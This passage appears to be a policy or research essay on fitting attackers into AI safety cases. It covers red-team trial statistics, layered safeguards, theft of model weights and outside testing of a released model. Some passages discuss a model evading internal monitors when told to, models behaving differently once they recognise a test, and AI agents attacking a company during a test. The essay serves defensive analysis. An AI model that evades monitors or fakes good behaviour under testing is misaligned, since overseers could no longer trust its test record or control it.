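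| Attackers left out | Experts, states, people who poison training data | Biology: experts with new pathogens (safeguards in preparation) | State weapons programs, covered by a higher threshold | Actors with high resources, at that threshold |
| Money and access | Under $30,000; ordinary access; can buy jailbreaks | Several accounts; stolen accounts of trusted customers | Realistic access and resources | Set for each safety case |
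| Attempts and time | Over two weeks per plot, with unlimited tries | Repeated attempts across sessions and accounts | Persistent attempts | Set for each safety case |
| Could testers adapt? | Yes, with a score for each answer | Yes, and some could read the model's reasoning | Yes, for cash rewards | Set for each safety case |
| What reopens the judgment | A forecast that risk will pass the threshold; one month to act | Newly found jailbreaks, through a rapid-response program | Newly found jailbreaks; since 2026, regular Risk Reports | Monitoring after release |

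Competitors' conduct can also lead a developer to loosen its own safety requirements. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that relaxing them does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not protect its models adequately. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company's main reason was that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not.

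The argument that a model adds little to existing danger has some merit, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from a jailbreak. But it doesn't show that the model resists attack, and readers of a safety case need to know which of the two claims the developer is making.

### Theft of the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own computers, where the developer cannot screen his requests, ban him or install a patch. He can also train the model to stop refusing. A single theft would therefore defeat almost all of the safeguards at once, even if they were independent of one another.

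*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank RAND, defines five levels of protection according to the attacker each should probably stop. Its figures for people, time and money roughly describe a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
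| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are the closest thing AI security has to a design basis threat, and unlike the nuclear version, they are public. But RAND cannot require anyone to adopt a level, so each developer chooses its own.

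Google has adopted a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, explains that the standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Those are roughly the attackers that define RAND's level 3, though Google does not label its standard as level 3.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was meant to stop theft by attackers who don't work for a state. The 2025 policy excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically. Shortly before the standard first applied to a released model, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could request lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The resulting standard is close to level 3, except that it leaves out the insiders with the most opportunity to steal the weights.

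The Astra card describes OpenAI's security measures without naming a RAND level. They include access controls, limits on data leaving the network, systems to detect the theft of weights, a program for insider risk, and encryption of saved copies of Astra. To compare these measures with other developers', a reader would need to know how large an attack they are meant to stop. *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers, sets level 3 as the minimum.

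None of the three developers has adopted a standard that promises protection from a determined state, and such protection may be impossible at present. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Anthropic responded by dividing its policy into measures it will take regardless of what others do and measures it recommends for the whole industry.

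The two lists, unlike a nuclear plant's design basis threat, let outsiders see how far the protection Anthropic will provide on its own falls short of what it thinks the industry needs. The lists do not close that gap. Many of the company's former commitments are now goals, and it publicly grades its own progress toward them.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not make materially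 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will be much more useful if the auditors examine a company's assumptions about attackers instead of only checking that the company followed its own framework.

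The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and secure them adequately. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which covers attackers in more detail than the American laws do. Companies that sign it must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. When they test a model for dangerous abilities, they must try to draw out as much of its ability as a misuser realistically could. They must also update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that the justification for releasing it no longer holds.

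OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. It has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate section on security.

Under all of these rules, the company describes the attackers it plans to defend against, whereas the regulator does this for nuclear plants. A company probably knows more about its model than any regulator, so there is good reason to let it write the first draft. But it also has to pay for defenses against every attacker it includes, which gives it a reason to leave some out. California's ban on misleading statements gives the published assumptions some legal force, although it would be hard to prove that a company misled anyone by assuming weaker attackers than it ended up facing.

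### What outsiders have found

A safety document is good evidence of what a company assumes and chooses to disclose, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true. For example, when OpenAI writes that its testers could read the model's reasoning, it is reporting something it did, but its claim that a novice would need repeated help is a prediction about people it doesn't know. A public document may also leave out an attacker that the company considered in an internal report.

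Outside tests can check some of the claims. The research group SecureBio gave Astra a set of biological requests that it thought the model should refuse. The version with safeguards refused 82.9 percent, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave substantive answers to about one in six. In OpenAI's own tests, the model without the surrounding safeguards responded safely to 99.8 percent of severe requests and 97 percent of those with both harmless and harmful uses. The tests used different questions, and OpenAI and SecureBio may disagree about which answers are dangerous. SecureBio had noted that the earlier model's answers, excluding refusals, varied widely in risk.

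SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a clearer problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Among the several versions tested, an early one with the separate biological screening programs switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full safeguards refused all such requests, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the problem.

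The finding matters because OpenAI trains its models and its screening programs separately so that they will not share weaknesses. For this kind of request, the early version had lost most of one layer of protection, and a test of the complete product would not have revealed the loss. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. That is a good result from outside review, but a perfect score on the test that exposed the flaw is weaker evidence of how the new version would handle requests nobody has tried.

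SecureBio had access for about three weeks before the release. It reported preliminary findings after four days and received updated versions a week later. An attacker would have had less access but could keep trying for as long as the model was on sale. Monitoring might catch such an attacker, though in OpenAI's tests Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try.

Other outsiders have criticized the rules rather than the models. In 2025 *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. Astra reached that level the following year, and the company had to settle its safeguards while preparing the model for release. The outside analysis of Google's framework supports the stricter security standard but describes the new governance section as thin, with limited accountability to anyone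 outside the company. Google's internal reviewers may well be rigorous, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. In the Clymer case, the red team cannot own shares, a rule that is meant to remove this kind of incentive.

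## How to put an attacker into an AI safety case

Engineers had to account for attackers in safety cases well before anyone wrote one for an AI model. The safety case for a hospital pump or a chemical plant can be sound yet leave out anyone who wants the system to fail, and since the early 2010s engineers have tried several ways of including attackers.

### Adding security to an existing case

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) examines, claim by claim, the outline of a safety case for a device such as an infusion pump. The top claim, that the pump in use works properly, divides into a claim about the present and one about the future. The claim about the present depends on staff training, the pump's settings, and an evaluation of a sample pump.

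The hazards stay the same when an attacker appears, since an overdose harms the patient whoever caused it. But the chance that a hazard leads to an accident changes, and several claims become much harder to support:

- Environment. Safety engineers often leave the surroundings implicit. Now they have to write down who might attack and with what resources.
- Supply. The case claims that the pumps a hospital receives match the sample. SolarWinds' customers relied on a similar claim about their updates.
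- Tools. Engineers already have to justify their trust in the software they build and test with. They must now consider that a tool might insert code or deliberately fail to report a fault.
- The future. Protections weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the time a hospital can keep the pump.
- Secrecy. The case needs a new claim, that the pump does not leak information that would help an attacker.

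Security can also get in the way of safety, for example if a nurse has to find a password in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety. They worked with a skeleton case, so their paper is good evidence that a large part of a safety case has to change, but not that the changed case makes anything safer.

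*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) finds that many publications treat safety cases and security cases as the same thing. It points out that the two differ in practice, because engineers share safety information widely but treat threat analyses as sensitive. Outside reviewers therefore tend to see the least of the threat analysis, which is the part that most needs review.

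### Starting from the loss

William Young, a US Air Force colonel, and Nancy Leveson, the critic of HRO research, proposed a different method in 2013. STPA-Sec extends a technique for analyzing accidents, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to cover attacks. An analyst working on a cruiser's air defenses would do the following:

1. Name the losses that nobody can accept, such as shooting down a friendly jet.
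2. Identify the hazards that lead to them.
3. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
4. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that do harm if someone gives them, withholds them or mistimes them.
5. Work out how each could come about, by accident or by attack.

The analyst considers the attacker only at the last step. A crew that mistakes a jet for a missile may fire at it whether a broken transponder or a forged signal misled them, and one remedy may deal with both causes. The analyst also doesn't have to guess at the start who the attackers are. The method has had some success. Syracuse University describes it and a derivative as the foundation of the Air Force's mission analysis.

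*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. The system was a swarm of drones that guards a base, with AI controllers and one human operator. A blue team used STPA-Sec to choose defenses. A red team, which knew little about the design, used a modified version to plan attacks. It came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 at least partly succeeded.

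Intruders disguised as friendly soldiers failed because the blue team had given its own soldiers tags that the drones could read. But the team had no defense against decoys. In line with one of the nuclear navy's six principles, the drones automatically left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so an attacker could use a decoy to lure them away from the real threat.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks. This is plausible because blue foresaw ten of them, but no other team defended the same drones with a different method. Red and blue also used versions of the same analysis, so they may have overlooked the same things. For at least one attack, which used visual patterns to confuse the drones' image recognition, the team decided that only a practical test could determine the result.

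*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019) describes a small Norwegian comparison in which Torkildson, Li and Johnsen analyzed a three-meter model of an autonomous ship with STPA-Sec, then added five other methods of finding threats. Diagramming the ship's data flows revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption. Two of the other methods found one each, another found two and the last found none. The researchers also found more safety risks when they did the security analysis first. They already knew the ship, though, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

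STPA-Sec tends to miss attacks that don't disrupt a system's operation. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* similarly criticizes the method for neglecting data confidentiality. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, because a thief can copy a model's weights without giving an unsafe command or interrupting service.

### Standards that refer the problem elsewhere

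The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, requires engineers to consider malevolent action when they analyze hazards and risks. It sets no other security requirements and refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

IEC (2019) published TR 63069, guidance on using the two together. Ladkin (2019) describes its central idea in *IEC TR 63069*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Somebody establishes a "security environment", and the safety engineers then analyze risk inside it, assuming that security is taken care of. *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis* (Ladkin, 2020) criticizes this notion as "overly-strong".

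The division of labor is convenient because few people are expert in both fields, but it makes the safety case depend on a claim its writers have not examined. The smaller Polish heat plant relied on an unexamined claim about its private network. An AI safety case has the same weakness if it analyzes misuse by customers but assumes in one line that nobody will steal the model.

### What to assume about the attacker

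All of these methods leave the writer of a safety case to decide how capable the attacker is. One option is to describe the attacker in writing, as nuclear regulators do in a design basis threat and Clymer and colleagues do with their novice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope among the four components of any safety case, and the description belongs there. A red team can then imitate the attacker described, and a critic can object to a particular line of the description.

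However, the people who describe the attacker often pay for the defenses too, which gives them a reason to set convenient limits on what the attacker can do. They can do this without being dishonest. The NRC's staff may well have believed their own reasons for assuming a smaller vehicle bomb. Bloomfield and colleagues warn about threats beyond the design basis, including those nobody thought of and those somebody knew about but dismissed as incredible.

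A second option is to state limits on what attackers can do and then assume they do the worst possible thing within them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a formula for a gate that checks each action of an AI agent. Suppose tests on ordinary use put the chance of an unsafe action during a task at no more than *δ*. If the task has *H* steps and an attacker within the limits can raise the chance of a miss by at most *η* at each step, the bound becomes

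min(1, *δ* + *H* × *η*).

This example uses invented values of 1 percent for *δ* and 50 for *H*. If *η* is 0.1 percentage points, the chance of an unsafe action is at most 6 percent. If *η* is 2 points, the formula gives an upper bound of 100 percent, which is true of any probability.

This is safer than trusting a test on honest users, but the whole argument now depends on the attacker's limits. No safety case can hold against an attacker with unlimited money and time, who could bribe the staff, steal the model or build another one. Even a limited attacker may be too strong for the defense. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that if attackers can produce every score that honest use produces, a gate that judges by the score must block everything to avoid missing any attacks.

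Finally, the writer can assign probabilities to different attackers, as Clymer and colleagues do when they estimate how long novices will persist. A company needs such estimates to calculate expected harm and compare it with a model's benefits. But there is hardly any data, and a few rare attackers may account for most of the risk. Suppose 99 attackers in 100 have a 0.01 percent chance of success and the other has a 30 percent chance. That one attacker accounts for about 97 percent of the expected successes. If there are three such attackers in 100, the risk is about three times as high, and no company could tell from its attack records whether there was one or three. Attackers can also change their plans in response to the defense, a problem Brown and Cox raised about terrorism forecasts.

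A single safety case can use all of these options, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. Testers need a written description of the attacker. If that attacker can choose among several known routes, the case should assume they take the one that works best for them. The case also has to estimate the number of attackers as a probability, however rough. Companies will still be tempted to describe an attacker whose limits suit them. To counter this, someone who does not pay for the defenses can write or approve the description, and the company can also publish the result for an attacker one step stronger. RAND's five levels would provide the steps for theft.

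### What 3,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help with a dangerous project. It protects the model with refusal training, filters and account bans. Its red team makes 3,000 attempts to get forbidden help, and all of them fail.

If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is no higher than that. A bound ten times lower would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

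After release, people might make 100,000 similar attempts, of which about 100 would succeed at a rate of 0.1 percent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 100 successes. It also cannot show who would get the answers. This matters because 100 curious people with one answer each may do no harm, but one person with a method that always works could collect all 100 answers.

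The calculation depends on counting independent trials correctly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. If the 3,000 attempts came from 60 testers who made 50 each and adjusted as they went, the company has 60 trials. The bound is then 4.9 percent per campaign, where a campaign means everything one attacker tries.

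Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because many prompts are rewordings of one another. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's adjustment reduces 3,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 880 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 0.34 percent.

Published results can leave it unclear what counted as a trial. Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur notes that the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users would want to know the share of answers that were harmful, because they receive individual answers.

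Running more trials does not make up for testing the wrong thing. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found them clearly different. The difference may not matter, since attackers do not write like ordinary users, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with. The bound also no longer holds if attackers adapt beyond what the testers tried, which is how most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested failed.

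The company can at least check its testers. Kaur suggests giving them a model known to have the weakness and seeing how often they find it. Suppose they succeed in 90 percent of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10 percent against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. With a fixed list, the company would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing harm, to get equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

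### Rebuilding the argument

A better safety case starts from attack campaigns. The numbers in this example are invented. The company's case describes the attacker as a person or small group with ordinary accounts and modest funds. The company expects 50 serious campaigns in the next six months, and guesses that one in 100 attackers who got full help would go on to do serious harm. It will release the model only if the expected number of such harms in that period is below 0.02.

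The 60 testers spent 80 hours each, so their failure is evidence only about attackers who give up within 80 hours. If one in ten of the 50 attackers would persist longer, a cautious company counts those five as successful. They alone add 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 to the total, which is over the limit. The company therefore runs 30 new campaigns of 400 hours each, which only one attacker in 100 would exceed. All 30 fail. Because there are fewer campaigns, the upper bound on the success rate rises to 9.5 percent, but the most persistent attackers now add only 0.005. The total falls from 0.072 to 0.052, which is still over the limit.

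Testing alone could bring the total below 0.02, but it would take 98 clean campaigns of 400 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work. Detection takes less work. Suppose account monitoring missed no more than 20 percent of campaigns in separate tests where the testers tried to avoid notice. If monitoring fails independently of the other safeguards, both fail in at most 1.9 percent of campaigns.

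They may not be independent. An attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account might get past both. *SAGE* (2026) gives a bound for layered safeguards with a common cause. If a share *γ* of campaigns defeats every layer at once, and the layers otherwise fail independently at rates *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the chance that both fail is

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *ε*₁ × *ε*₂.

The result is never less than *γ*.

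| Evidence in the case | Expected harms in six months (limit 0.020) |
|---|---|
| 60 clean campaigns of 80 hours | 0.072 |
| 30 clean campaigns of 400 hours | 0.052 |
| The same, with independent monitoring | 0.014 |
| The same, with a 2 percent common cause | 0.024 |
| The same, with a 1 percent common cause | 0.019 |

A company that assumed independence would get 0.014 and release the model, but with a 2 percent common cause it should not. It could halve the common cause, perhaps by checking trusted accounts more strictly, or run another 30 long campaigns, which would barely bring the total below the limit. If the common cause were above about 3 percent, no amount of testing would be enough.

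The table still treats each campaign as separate, but a published jailbreak would help all of them at once, so it matters how quickly the company responds. Suppose the company takes 14 days to notice and block a leaked method, and the dangerous project needs 30 days of help. An attacker who starts on the day of the leak loses access about halfway through. A patient attacker could keep that progress and resume at the next leak, so two leaks would give 28 days of help and a third would be enough to finish.

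This margin depends on how good the model is. If a better version cuts the project to ten days, anyone who starts in the first four days after a leak can finish. At 50 campaigns in six months, that is about one attacker per leak. This would add 0.011 to the total and put the company well over its limit, even though nobody has weakened a safeguard.

The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs are guesses. If there are 100 serious campaigns instead of 50, every figure in the table doubles. The main advantage over reporting "3,000 attempts, no successes" is that a critic can see which guess matters and ask for better evidence on it.

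### When the case should expire

The figures cover six months, so the case should end after six months unless somebody renews it. Some events should reopen it sooner:

- a third leaked method, or any leak that takes more than 14 days to close;
- a change to the model or its tools that shortens the dangerous project;
- more serious campaigns than the company expected, or one by an attacker outside the written description;
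- a new attack program that defeats a stored copy of the model and its safeguards.

An expiry date does little unless it has a consequence, so the company could commit to restricting access if nobody has renewed the case by then. Renewal might still become a formality, especially if the product is popular. Repeating the long campaigns twice a year would also take 24,000 hours. To reduce that work, the company could retest only the parts whose assumptions no longer hold, provided that somebody outside the product team decides which those are.

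Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a test before release cannot rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system has passed and acts afterwards. A stricter test does not help if the approval is permanent and nobody checks the system again, so someone with the power to withdraw approval has to keep monitoring it.

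Singh tried this on simulated tasks for an AI agent under attack. Monitoring that could permanently stop the agent reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run of 24 tasks. Part of the reduction came from the agent doing less work, since it completed only about 12 tasks on average before it finished or was stopped. Violations per task fell from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 percent. At that rate, an operator would lose a useful system in about one run out of 16 and might switch the monitor off.

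### Whether the model counts as an adversary

Clymer and colleagues also considered whether the model itself, rather than a person, might be the attacker, behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. They gave three reasons to leave this out of their case. If a model had bad goals, those goals would probably not lead it to help a novice do harm. Their assistant could not cause a large-scale disaster alone. And language models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing.

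The first reason is about motive and may hold for some time, but the other two are about what models could do in 2025 and weaken as models improve. After the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, a developer can hardly reuse those two without new evidence.

OpenAI's framework already partly treats the model as a possible attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from it stating that if a highly capable model proves able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards may have to hold despite that. The same evaluation gives the framework only 10 percent for stating the assumptions its assurance depends on.

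People who want every safety case to count the model as a possible attacker base their argument on what test results can show. A chance fault appears in tests about as often as in use, so a long clean record is evidence of reliability. But if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves accordingly, the record may be very weak evidence. Kaur adds that if the model chooses one way of behaving once it infers a test, all the results together can reveal only that choice. Copies of a model may also share a fault, which would make it a common cause of failure across every customer.

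Others reply that calling a model an "adversary" attributes plans to a program whose failures may be ordinary training errors. No safety case can hold against a model assumed to be capable of anything, just as none can hold against a human attacker with unlimited abilities, so the only way to meet that standard is not to release the model. There is also no record from which to estimate how likely a model is to act as an adversary, and money spent on this possibility can't be spent on stopping people who are already attacking.

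STPA-Sec removes part of the dispute because it lets an analyst look for unsafe actions without deciding whether anyone intended them. Walsh and colleagues make the general point that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws. But intent, or something that works like it, still affects how much an analyst can conclude from a test that finds no problems. The disagreement is largely about whether a model's behavior in tests reliably predicts its later behavior.

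A developer could take a middle course and assume that the model may misuse any ability it has shown in tests. This sets a definite limit on the threat, but the limit may be too low if the model can hide abilities from testers. The developer would then need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as evidence that restrictions on its access hold whatever it tries.

In the example, the results of the 30 long campaigns apply to customers only if the model treats them as it treated the testers. A company that counts the model as a possible adversary has to state this as a separate claim and support it with separate evidence. If the company later found that the model behaved differently when it recognized a test, the company would have to reopen the safety case at once, however many campaigns had failed.
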